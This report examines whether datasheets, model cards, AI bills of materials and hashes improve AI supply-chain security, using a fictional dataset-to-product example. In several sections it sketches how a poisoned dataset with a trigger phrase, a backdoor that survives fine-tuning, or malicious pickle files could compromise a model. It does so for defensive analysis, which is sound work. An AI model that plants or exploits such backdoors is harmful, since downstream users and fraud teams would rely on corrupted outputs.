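# Documentation standards for AI datasets and models, and whether they improve security

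## What dataset and model records are, and how they could improve security

Documentation of an AI dataset or model is a record of what it contains, where it came from and how people may use it. Such records range from several pages of prose to a short string of characters that a computer can check quickly. Developers write them for many reasons, including to help others judge whether a model suits a task. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which security agencies of eight countries issued jointly in March 2026, advises organisations to require an inventory of AI components and to choose models whose documentation lists training data sources and known limitations. This advice assumes that a record can make an attack less likely or less harmful, but whether it can depends a good deal on where the attack enters.

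### From dataset D to the firm's product

In a fictional example, a developer trains and publishes model A, a general-purpose language model. Someone else publishes dataset D, a large collection of customer messages, each labeled with the department that should answer it. A third party trains A further on D and publishes the result as model B. A firm downloads B and uses it to build a product that sorts incoming messages into queues such as billing, complaints and suspected fraud.

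D is training data, the examples from which a model learns a pattern. A and B are models. A draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), counts only the architecture and parameters as the model. The architecture is the layout of the calculation. The parameters, which engineers usually call weights, are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts step by step until the model's outputs fit the examples. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from weights that already work. B began as a copy of A, so the third party needed only a modest dataset to make it, and B may have inherited A's flaws.

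The firm found B on a model hub, a public site for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face, the largest, holds more than two million models. B's AI supply chain is everything it depends on: the data, the earlier model, the software libraries that load and run it, the hardware and any outside services. The firm sees very little of this chain because it has only B's files and whatever B's publisher chose to write on the hub page. It did not observe the collection of D and may not know that A exists.

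### How an attack could reach the product

An attacker could poison the data, for instance by adding messages to D that contain an odd phrase and are labeled "routine", so that B learns to keep messages with that phrase out of the fraud queue. This is hard to spot in a large dataset, especially if the tampering happened at the source.

The attacker could instead plant a backdoor in model A, which would then behave normally until a particular input triggered it. Fine-tuning on clean data may leave the backdoor in place, so the firm would be unwise to rely on it. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats this kind of attack as one of three ways into the supply chain of AI agents. Its test follows the path from A to B by training a model on poisoned examples and then on clean ones. NCSC New Zealand and its partners list fine-tuning among the techniques that can reduce some poisoning, with some loss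 of performance.

A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code. Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, allows a file to run commands on the computer that loads it, so the damage can happen before B sorts any messages. The firm may instead download the wrong file because an attacker has replaced the original or uploaded a lookalike under a name close to B's. Finally, the fault may lie in a software component, such as an outdated library with a known vulnerability, which exposes the product even if the model itself is sound.

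Developers discuss some of these problems far more than others. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) analysed 753 posts about security from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found problems with third-party software packages in 24% of the posts and counted 85 instances of unsafe file loading. Data integrity problems appeared in under 4% of the posts, and specific fixes for data problems in under 1%. These figures measure only what developers notice and write down. Developers can look up the version number of a vulnerable library, but victims of a successful poisoning don't notice it and so don't post about it. The low figure for data is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

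### Three families of record

Descriptions are written answers for people to read. A datasheet for D would set out who collected the messages, how, and what they should not be used for, and a model card for B would cover its purpose, training, test results and limits. Descriptions are useful because they can hold almost anything, including doubts and reasons, but readers usually have to trust the publisher.

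Inventories are structured lists that software can search. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes the older kind, the software bill of materials (SBOM), as a "nested inventory" of the elements in an application. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. For the firm's product, it would list the libraries and their versions, B, and ideally A and D. The link from B back to A is lineage, which connects a model or dataset to its ancestors and descendants. Lineage is part of provenance, the wider history of who made a thing and how.

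Cryptographic evidence lets a computer check a claim. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key or identity approved a file and that the file has not changed since. An attestation is a signed statement about how something was made, for example that B came from this copy of A, this copy of D and this training script.

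In practice, one record can combine these families. The guidelines of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which call an AIBOM an "SBOM for AI", include fields for the hash of each model and dataset and for a signature by the inventory's author. But a signature only proves who issued the inventory, so if the author wrongly believed that D contained no outside contributions, the signed inventory is still wrong.

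One serious attempt to base security on an inventory stalled because the inventory could describe a model without proving the description true. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The team began with a broad AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in ten categories. They found that completing the form did not help them understand the security risks, that many entries relied on publishers' statements nobody could verify, and that filling it in by hand would not scale. They then tried it on Meta's Llama 3.3 models and an in-house platform, where many questions asked for information the publisher had never released. For the last pilot, they instead used software to generate the evidence by scanning and testing the model itself. These findings are one laboratory's experience rather than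 a measurement, but they come from people who wanted the inventory to work.

### Four routes from a record to security

**The writer notices a problem.** Suppose the people behind D are filling in a datasheet. When they reach the question about where the messages came from, they discover that several thousand arrived through a web form that anyone could use, and they remove them. Amironesei and Dunietz distinguish effects like this, which would occur even if the organisation threw the document away before release, from effects that arise when outsiders read it. They add that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions.

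For a documentation question to prevent a security problem, it has to address that problem, and the writer has to find the true answer while there is still time to change the data, and then change it. The writer also has to recognise the danger. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites interviews in which 24% of machine learning practitioners had not heard of any of the common attack types the interviewers named, including poisoning. Someone in that group could accurately describe collecting data through a public web form and see nothing wrong with it. Appel also warns that the person filling in a security section may not have the necessary information, so their answers may be incomplete or false.

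**The user chooses a different model or configures it differently.** The firm reads B's model card, sees that strangers contributed to D, and picks another model. Or it sees that B comes as a pickle file and insists on a format that holds only weights. This depends on more conditions. The record must exist, contain the relevant fact and be true; someone at the firm must find and understand it; and the firm must have an alternative it is willing to pay for.

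There is some evidence on whether developers check models before using them, and it is discouraging. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. In a closer analysis of 1,156 Python files, none of the recurring patterns of use included a check on the model's origin or any step to make it safe, and some developers had switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code.

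The numbers probably overstate how careless developers are. The most-referenced model is a dummy that Hugging Face itself publishes for automated tests. A model's name in a code file doesn't show whether the developer saw the warning, and a method that looks for recurring patterns will miss a careful minority whose checks all look different. Even so, a flag from a security scanner is much harder to miss than a paragraph about data collection halfway down a model card. If thousands of projects still refer to flagged models, it would be surprising if such a paragraph had more influence on developers.

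**Someone detects an altered file.** The firm computes the hash of its copy of B, compares it with the one B's publisher posted, and refuses to load the file if the two differ. Nathanson and colleagues demonstrated this on a version of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model. They altered a single byte in one piece of the model, and their loader blocked that piece.

The check compares a file with a reference value, so it depends on having the right reference. If an attacker replaces the file and can also edit the page that displays the hash, the bad file will still match. A lookalike of B has a valid hash of its own, and a signature helps only if the firm knows whose signature to expect. A match also does not show that the file was harmless to begin with. If someone poisoned D before the publisher computed its hash, every later check will pass. NCSC New Zealand and its partners likewise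 say that verifying data covers its integrity against the source and does not catch changes made before publication.

Someone also has to run the check or build it into the software. Nguyen and colleagues point to the Datasets library, a widely used tool for downloading training data. By default, it skips comparing checksums (values that serve the same purpose as hashes) to save time. The developers in their examples did not change this setting.

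**The firm finds affected systems after a fault becomes known.** A researcher announces that A contains a backdoor. The firm searches its inventory for A, finds it listed as the parent of B, and takes the product offline that afternoon. Without the lineage entry, the firm would find nothing and leave the product online. This route can shorten the time the attack has to work, but it does not stop the attack from getting in.

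It depends on an inventory that someone made before the announcement and kept up to date with the version running. The names in the inventory must match those in the warning, someone must watch for warnings, and the firm must be able to replace B. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

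People build on flagged models often enough for this to matter. In the study of vulnerable models, Nguyen and colleagues found 136 flagged models that other people had used as a base for 419 derived models. Only 43 of the derived models were flagged themselves. Some of the rest are probably safe, because a derived model saved in a safer format does not inherit a fault in the parent's file. But one flagged text classifier had 24 descendants, of which only four had moved to the safer format, and nobody had scanned most of them. A firm that used an unscanned descendant would get no warning from the hub unless it knew the parent's name and looked it up.

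### What counts as an improvement

Security improves when fewer attacks succeed, people detect them sooner, they do less damage, or the firm recovers faster or at lower cost than it would have without the record. A model card for B shows only that a record exists. Every field may have an entry, but counting filled fields does not show whether the entries are true. Even if the entries are true and lead the firm to choose a different model, security may not improve, because the replacement may be just as vulnerable or the attacker may have been targeting the software library.

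Documentation could also weaken security. Amironesei and Dunietz note that it can give attackers information that helps them compromise a model, and that test results useful to an honest buyer are also useful to a dishonest one. For example, a public list of the defences B lacks would help attackers as much as it helps the firm.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) looks for lessons for AI in earlier technological disasters. It says that documentation tools are widely assumed to help communicate and reduce risk, and argues that this assumption needs to be studied where people use the tools. The paper accepts that preparing a document can give an organisation a clearer view of its risks, but says that the exercise can also become an expensive ritual.

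Appel proposes an experiment that would measure outcomes directly. An organisation would require some of its staff to write security documentation. Testers would then launch the same attacks on the systems those staff had documented and on systems without the new documentation, and compare how many succeeded. If the organisation chose the staff at random, a difference would be hard to attribute to anything other than the requirement. However, the design mostly tests whether writing a record makes the writer more careful. It would not detect the benefit to a firm that avoided B after reading its card, or to one that found A in its inventory within an hour of the announcement. Measuring those benefits would require counting something else, such as how many downstream users load a compromised model, or how many days pass between a public warning and the removal of the last affected copy.

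## What the standard templates ask

A template can help with a security problem only if it includes a question relevant to that problem. The two best-known templates, the datasheet for datasets and the model card for models, date from 2018. The papers that introduced them focus mainly on biased and unreliable systems and hardly mention attackers, but a few of the templates' questions are good security questions.

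### Datasheets

An electronic component such as a capacitor comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first circulated as a draft in March 2018, proposed the same for datasets. The paper's analogy is that bias in a dataset can spread through a whole machine learning system, just as a seemingly trivial variation in one component can have serious consequences for the system around it. The analogy is limited because a capacitor's datasheet complements international standards for making and testing capacitors, while a datasheet for a dataset has no such standards to complement.

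Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to reflect on how they collect, share and maintain their data, and users to have enough information to choose datasets well. They oppose automating the answers because creators would then skip that reflection. They ask creators to read every question before collecting any data and to write the answers as they work. For D, reading the questions early could matter more than any single question. If the publisher learns in the first week that it will have to explain how it checks outside contributions, it can still decide not to accept them through a public web form.

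The template has a little over fifty questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation (why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it), composition (what the records are, and whether they contain errors or sensitive content or rely on outside material), collection process, preprocessing/cleaning/labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance.

The questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" were refined over about a year. They were used to write trial datasheets for two existing datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews, and then tried with product teams at two large American technology companies. After these trials, the questions were reworded to discourage yes-or-no answers, and many now end with a request to describe or explain. A section on legal and ethical considerations was also deleted because teams tended to avoid such questions when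 they were grouped together. Questions of that kind now appear in the sections about each stage of the work. The paper gives no figures for this, but it is a useful warning to anyone who wants to add a section on security.

Gebru and colleagues also state that they did not intend datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. These are two of the things a security reviewer would most want.

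### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion record for models, one or two pages long and released with the model. At the time, people often discovered bias in commercial systems only after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The core of the card is therefore test results broken down by group and condition, since a good average can conceal bad results for some people. One of the paper's two worked examples is a smile detector that was wrong unusually often when it classed older men as smiling.

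An average would also hide a backdoor in B. To break results down, however, the tester has to know which cases to separate. Mitchell and colleagues could name age and gender in advance, but nobody at the firm knows the attacker's phrase.

The card has nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, date, version, type, training method, licence and contact
- intended use, including uses to avoid
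- factors, meaning the groups, equipment and surroundings that might change performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, which hold the test results
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The template's requirements are loosest for training data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that details "may not be possible to provide", for instance because the data is proprietary, and then ask only for basic information about how the data is distributed across groups. Their second example, a card for a detector of toxic comments, describes the training data as proprietary and says briefly that it consists of comments from online forums, labeled by crowdworkers. This may be enough for a reader concerned about bias, but it is of little use to one concerned about poisoning, who needs to know who could have put text into the data.

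"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. Someone who deliberately put a backdoor in a model could still write an excellent card for it. The paper says cards are unlikely to be standardised tightly enough in the near term to prevent misleading ones, and recommends using other tools alongside them, including outside audits and adversarial testing.

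### A datasheet for D and a model card for B

Suppose D's publisher keeps the several thousand messages from the public web form and describes them honestly. An abridged datasheet might look like this, where the last column shows what a security reviewer at the firm could do with each answer.

| Group | Question, shortened | Answer for D | Use to a security reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and why? | A data consultancy, to train models that route customer messages | Slight: gives a name to look into |
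| Composition | Does each record have a label? | Yes, one of nine departments | Some: allows a search for odd patterns under one label |
| Composition | Does the dataset rely on outside resources? | No, the files contain all the text | Strong: leaves no external link for an attacker to take over |
| Collection process | How did you acquire the data? | 196,000 messages from three retailers and 4,000 from a public web form | Strong: shows where a stranger could insert text |
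| Preprocessing, cleaning, labeling | What did you do to the data? | Took out names and duplicates; contractors chose the labels | Some: shows who could mislabel messages |
| Uses | Are there tasks to avoid? | Final decisions about fraud | Some: warns the firm about its fraud queue |
| Distribution | How will you distribute it? | As a download from a model hub | Slight: offers no way to check the copy |
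| Maintenance | Can others contribute, and does anyone check what they send? | Yes; one person reads a sample each month | Strong: a sample could easily miss a few dozen poisoned messages |

The maintenance question is nearly a question about poisoning, because Gebru and colleagues ask whether anyone will validate outside contributions, how, and if not, why not. After reading the answer, the reviewer would want to set the 4,000 messages aside and inspect them. That may be impossible, because a datasheet describes sources in prose and no question requires the publisher to label each message with its source.

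B's card, by the third party that fine-tuned it, might read as follows.

| Section | Entry for B | Use to a security reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1.2, March 2026; text classifier; contact address | Some: lets the firm match its copy to a warning about that version |
| Intended use | Sorting customer messages in English | Slight |
| Factors | Message length, dialect, type of business | Slight |
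| Metrics | Share of messages sent to the right queue; share of fraud reports missed | Slight |
| Evaluation data | 10,000 messages held back from D | Strong: the test shares its source with the training data |
| Training data | The rest of D, with a link to its datasheet | Strong: leads the reviewer to the web form |
| Quantitative analyses | 94% right overall, 91% on fraud reports, less on very short messages | Slight, and possibly misleading |
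| Ethical considerations | The messages come from real customers | Slight |
| Caveats and recommendations | Nobody has tested B outside retail | Some: marks a limit of the testing |

The entry on evaluation data helps the reviewer see that the 94% is weak evidence of safety. If an attacker scattered poisoned messages through D, some of them ended up in the test set, still falsely labeled "routine". When B sends one of those to the routine queue, the test counts the answer as correct. Testing on messages from another source would avoid these false labels, but it would still miss the backdoor unless one of the messages happened to contain the phrase.

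Neither document includes several facts that the firm needs, because the templates have no questions about them. The model card has no prompt for the model's parent, so B's publisher can complete all nine sections without mentioning A. Mitchell and colleagues volunteer in their smile detector's card that the model began as a face recognition model, but they do not name that model. Neither template has a question about the hash, the file format (which would reveal whether B is a pickle file), or the software that loads and runs the model. Poisoned data is therefore the only attack on the firm's product that the two templates address at all directly.

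### Shorter, narrower and machine-readable variants

Other templates of the same period are mostly narrower but better suited to a particular setting. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, are for language data. Gebru and colleagues note that they can record the native language or socioeconomic status of the people who labeled the data. That could help explain odd labels in D, but it would do little to expose malicious ones.

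Dataset nutrition labels and Google's Data Cards require less information than a datasheet does, so that busy teams might produce them. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a model is, calls for a data card that covers a dataset's features, records, intended uses, motivation and collection process. It also requires an open licence for the card, so an outsider who found an error could lawfully publish a corrected copy.

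IBM's FactSheets describe an AI service instead of a single model or dataset, so they are closer to the firm's finished product. One item is whether the service's datasets have datasheets. The IBM researchers also wanted FactSheets to cover security and provenance, along with purpose, performance and safety. Their proposal went further on security and provenance than datasheets and model cards did.

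Machine-readable formats make some of the missing facts easy to record. On Hugging Face, a publisher can list the licence, training datasets and base model in a block of structured metadata at the top of a model card. B's publisher could name A and D there in two lines. The hub also offers a guidebook and a web tool for writing cards, which *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 cards, lists among its resources. Publishers still leave many sections blank.

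Croissant, a dataset format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes the files themselves in more detail. For each file, it states where to get it, how its records are laid out and what its checksum is, in a form that loading software can read directly. If D had come with such a description, the third party's software could have used the checksums to detect a file that had changed since the publisher described it.

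### The NIST draft of July 2026

The most detailed recent attempt at a common template is the draft standard by Amironesei and Dunietz. It grew out of NIST's outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), and covers only public documentation. NIST plans to submit the finished text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards, where it may well change again. Use of the standard is voluntary, and the word "shall" marks only what a document must contain for its publisher to claim conformance.

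NIST asked for comments by 16 September 2026, ahead of a "subsequent (possibly final) revision" that it does not appear to have published by early December. The July text is unfinished, with placeholders for the introduction, the bibliography and an example of a machine-readable document.

The draft has a seven-field base template for datasets and an eight-field one for models. Each also comes with a default profile. A profile is a document that adapts a template to a setting by adding detail and stricter rules.

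| Field | Datasets, base | Datasets, default profile | Models, base | Models, default profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Required in some cases |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | – | – |
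| Design | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The base templates require only one field, which identifies the dataset or model. It must contain enough information for someone to determine whether a given dataset or model is the one documented. Read strictly, this is a security requirement, because a lookalike can copy the original's name and version number but not its hash. However, the draft makes cryptographic signatures optional, so a name and version number would presumably be enough.

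A requirement to fill in a field also does not extend to its subfields. Under the default dataset profile, publishers must enter something for composition and provenance, but the subfield for data sources is only recommended. A publisher who leaves a recommended field empty can still claim to conform, although a certification scheme built on the standard could be stricter. D's publisher could therefore probably conform by describing the format of the messages and any personal data in them, without mentioning the web form.

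Annex A, which holds the default profiles, includes several subfields that the older templates lack:

- For a dataset, the publisher may supply a signed list of hashes and a description of "data flows", meaning the chain of custody as the data passed from one organisation or process to the next.
- For a model, the publisher may supply a signature of the model in its saved form, and a lineage entry, where B's publisher would name A and describe the fine-tuning.
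- Test results may include the model's performance under adversarial conditions and the findings of outside red teams, people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses.
- Incident reports are recommended if the dataset or model was already in use before this version of the document.

Everything in the first three items is optional. The default model profile has no subfield for the file format. It also has none for the loading software, because only the architecture and parameters count as the model.

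One security-related subfield, an analysis of known vulnerabilities, risks and impacts, is compulsory for a dataset only if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to that dataset or to similar ones. This requirement will do little against an undetected attack, because it doesn't apply until someone discovers the poisoned messages in D or in a dataset like it. For models, the same analysis is only recommended, under the same condition.

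The guidance on how to write the documents may help security more than these fields do. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to start early, have each specialist describe their own part of the work, and appoint a "documentarian" who coordinates the specialists and raises concerns. If D's publisher followed this advice, the engineer who built the web form would describe it, instead of a colleague who had never heard of it. The default profiles also recommend an entry on how the organisation checked the document's accuracy, which may include who checked it and when.

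Anyone may write a further profile, which can add fields and make optional fields recommended or required, but cannot relax or contradict the base template. Amironesei and Dunietz give the example of a profile for medical data that requires a privacy policy, while a profile for astronomical images would leave it optional. A security agency could write a profile that requires lineage, signatures and data sources, and adds a subfield for the model's file format. It could take its terms for attacks from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy from November whose terms are intended for use in other standards. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

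### Appel's security questions

Appel would put security into the templates people already use. The original model card touches on it only under ethical considerations, in the prompts about risks, harms and mitigations. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) proposes recasting that section in terms of trustworthiness and risk management. Appel leaves it alone and adds a tenth section with five parts:

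- **Risk analysis:** how sensitive the data is, how widely people will use the model, who will have access, and what an attacker could gain.
- **Training and evaluation data:** where the data came from, and whether the developer cleaned it of suspicious examples or trained the model on attack examples to toughen it.
- **Model security:** any inspection or modification of the model to remove hidden behaviour, and any watermark that would help to identify it.
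- **Stealing and inference attacks:** limits on the number of queries, monitoring of users, authentication and secure storage, all of which make it harder to copy the model or extract its training data by questioning it.
- **Security testing:** whether anyone has tried to break the model, and what they found.

The datasheet gets four more questions, each in an existing group. The creator considers whether the dataset's purpose makes it a more likely target (motivation). They also state whether they took measures against attacks (preprocessing), whether a list of known successful attacks and malicious accesses exists (uses), and whether the dataset will receive security updates (maintenance).

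For D, the motivation question may be the best of the four. Appel gives financial calculations and law enforcement as examples of risky purposes, and D helps to decide which messages a fraud team sees. To answer the question, a publisher who had thought of D as a harmless set of customer complaints would have to imagine someone wanting to corrupt it, and could then easily think of the web form.

The question about known attacks is weaker. A "no" could mean that nobody has attacked the dataset, that someone did and the publisher missed it, or that nobody keeps a list of attacks. All four new questions are phrased for yes-or-no answers, which Gebru and colleagues had tried to discourage. It would be better to ask how the publisher looked for attacks and what it found.

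Their experience with product teams is also a reason not to put security in a tenth section of the model card. If teams skip legal and ethical questions that are grouped together, they may skip grouped security questions too. Spreading the questions through the template, as Appel does for datasheets, seems safer. But a single section is easier for a security reviewer to find, and easier to notice if left blank.

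Some of the new parts also fit a model like B poorly. Query limits and user authentication apply to a running service, but B's publisher only uploaded files. The publisher cannot say much about what an attacker would gain either, because it does not know that a firm will put B in front of a fraud queue. The firm could address both points, but only in documentation for its own product.

Appel's additions cover data sources, defences and testing, but leave most of the earlier gaps open. They include no prompt for the parent model, hash, file format or software libraries, so B's publisher could complete all ten sections without mentioning A or warning that B is a pickle file. Appel based the proposal on a literature review and suggested a trial of its effect on attacks, which has not been carried out.

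### Whether the answers help attackers

Anyone can read the answers to security questions in public documentation. Appel raises this objection to the proposal, saying that the details might help an adversary design targeted attacks and so increase the risk. Appel thinks the danger is greatest for publicly available and open-source models.

Appel also says that a good defence makes an attack much more expensive at little expense to the defender. By that standard, the objection is stronger for some entries than for others. A hash doesn't help anyone attack B, and it takes the publisher seconds to produce. The file format is obvious to anyone who downloads the file. The name of B's parent could help an attacker who already knows a weakness in A, but such a person could often work out the relationship by comparing the two sets of weights, which the firm probably wouldn't think to do.

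Other entries reveal more. An attacker can learn from D's datasheet that there is a public form and that one person reads a monthly sample of what comes in. B's card shows which model will be trained on the submissions. This is enough for a fair plan to poison the next version. An exact query limit similarly helps someone trying to copy a hosted model, because it shows how slowly to send queries to avoid being cut off.

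The opposite of Appel's view is arguably true for models with open weights. An attacker who has downloaded B can already study its parameters and try thousands of inputs in private, so a paragraph about B's defences adds little. Publishing the same paragraph is riskier for the operator of a hosted model, because outsiders otherwise see only the model's answers. The information that remains dangerous to publish about an open model is mostly about people and processes, such as who checks contributions and how often.

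Amironesei and Dunietz treat the problem as a trade-off between informativeness, which means giving readers as much as they need, and "judiciousness", which means including only what is relevant, useful and suitable for the public. They say that releasing a fact that is useful to both honest readers and attackers can require careful judgment. They offer no rule for deciding, and it is hard to see how a general standard could.

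They do expect organisations to keep fuller records internally and to give customers, partners and regulators more than they give the public. The template is also modular, so a publisher can condense or omit a part without rewriting the rest. D's public datasheet could state that strangers contributed 4,000 messages, while a private version could give the details of the monthly check. The European Union's documentation form for general-purpose models is also shared only with authorities and companies that build on the model.

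Restricted disclosure works when the publisher knows who its users are. The firm in the example downloaded B from a public hub without signing anything, as most users of open models do. It has no contract entitling it to the private version of the card and may not know that one exists. If the public card leaves the security section blank, the firm cannot tell whether the publisher withheld its findings or never checked.

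## How completely and accurately the templates are filled in

Blank sections are common. In 2022, most models on Hugging Face had no model card, and most existing cards left out limitations and test results. Coverage has improved since, especially for popular models. Researchers have mostly measured whether a card exists and which headings or words it contains, and have done much less to check whether the entries are true.

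### Surveys from 2022 and 2023

*What's documented in AI?* covers the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, of which 32,111 (43%) had a model card. The researchers used software to search the cards for keywords that mark each usual section. For example, they treated a mention of CO2 as a sign of a section on environmental impact.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
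|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The high figure for training is less useful to a security reviewer than it looks, because only 33% of the training sections discussed the training data. About 40% discussed settings such as batch size. Multiplying the 33% by the share of cards with a training section suggests that a quarter of the cards, and so about one model in ten, had a training section that described the data. B's card would lead the firm to D only if it included such a description. Sections on evaluation and limitations also became rarer as the number of models grew.

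Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, had people read the cards instead of relying on keywords. They drew a random sample of 378 from the 21,902 non-empty model cards on the hub in July 2022, and two of the researchers compared each section's content with its heading. About 58% of the cards had a heading for training data, but more than half of those headings had nothing under them. The same was true of intended use. In 22% of the cards, the text under model details did not match the heading. Only one card in the sample had a section on caveats and recommendations.

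Roughly one model in ten had any text under a training data heading by this count, too. The figure is more believable because two quite different methods gave nearly the same answer.

Dataset documentation was worse. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that only 28% of the hub's 6,758 datasets had a card with anything in it. Of the 321 cards they read, 18% gave the source of the data and 12% listed who had labeled it, the two facts about a dataset that matter most to a security reviewer. At those rates, about one dataset in twenty had a documented source.

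*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 58% of the 24,065 datasets on the Hugging Face hub in March 2023 had a card file, but only 31% had a card with content. Of the cards for the 100 most-downloaded datasets, 86% had something in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on limitations, biases and social impact made up only 2.1% of the text.

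A firm that used only famous models and datasets would therefore have found much better documentation than these averages suggest. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. But B is a niche model, so it is probably one of the thousands that few people download.

### Model cards since 2025

The hub had grown about thirtyfold by December 2025, when Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models. About a third of them (753,881) had no README, the file that holds the card. This is a clear improvement on 2022, when more than half of models had none, but the count doesn't measure what the files contain. Fourteen of the READMEs were enormous because they contained model weights instead of text.

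In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models with freely available weights in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 85% stated a licence. However, the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and omitted what the developer had tested and how the model had failed.

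Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose, in any standard form, which other models influenced theirs. A developer may train a model on text that another model wrote, or have another model grade its answers. The new model can pick up behaviour this way without sharing weights with the older one, so even a card that names the base model may omit other models that influenced the new one. The paper gives no count of these omissions.

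Among the top 500 cards, differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related words. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many such words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

Popular models have better cards than obscure ones, but among popular models, more downloads do not mean a fuller card. The second finding is compatible with the surveys from 2022 and 2023, and with *Learning From the Best* (2026), which reports that 12 of 18 sampled cards for popular models had explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The link between popularity and good cards also doesn't show that cards attract users. The 2022 study tested that separately by adding cards to 42 models.

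Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded each topic in a smaller set of 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially. These cards are a small selection and the researchers measured them differently, so the figure for metrics can't be read as a sixfold rise since 2022.

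The cards had 947 different section names between them, including 97 for information about use. If a firm screens hundreds of models with software that looks for a section called "Training Data", it will miss the same information under other names, so a person would have to read every card.

### What large developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 pieces of information about their main general-purpose model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, covers 13 companies. Two team members judged each item separately, and the companies could then respond. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

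The fall since 2024 is probably smaller than it looks. Only nine of the 100 criteria are unchanged and 55 are new, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time: Alibaba (26), DeepSeek (32), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, though the criteria also changed, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, reports that 30% of the companies the centre contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier.

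Training data has been a weak point in all three editions. In 2025, companies earned an average of 15% of the points on the five items about the data's size, make-up and availability, and eight of the 13 earned none. Seven companies disclosed which other models theirs were derived from. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results for, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memorised answers.

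IBM, however, scored 95 and earned every point for data and computing power. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly all of this information and stay in business, although a company facing copyright lawsuits over its training data may risk more by doing so.

### Why completeness is a weak measure

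Keyword counts take little effort, but they can be badly wrong. Chae and colleagues searched for lists of words based on a NIST risk framework and found at least one word from the information security list in 288 of the 500 cards, more than for any other topic. But that list includes "capabilities", "availability" and "integrity", so a card that mentions a model's multilingual capabilities counts as covering information security. It also counts as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, because the list for those includes every word that starts with "capabilit".

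Headings can be just as misleading, because a tool or template may insert "Training data" with only a note that more information is needed, and a simple search will count the section as present. The empty sections that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found show that headings often have nothing useful under them.

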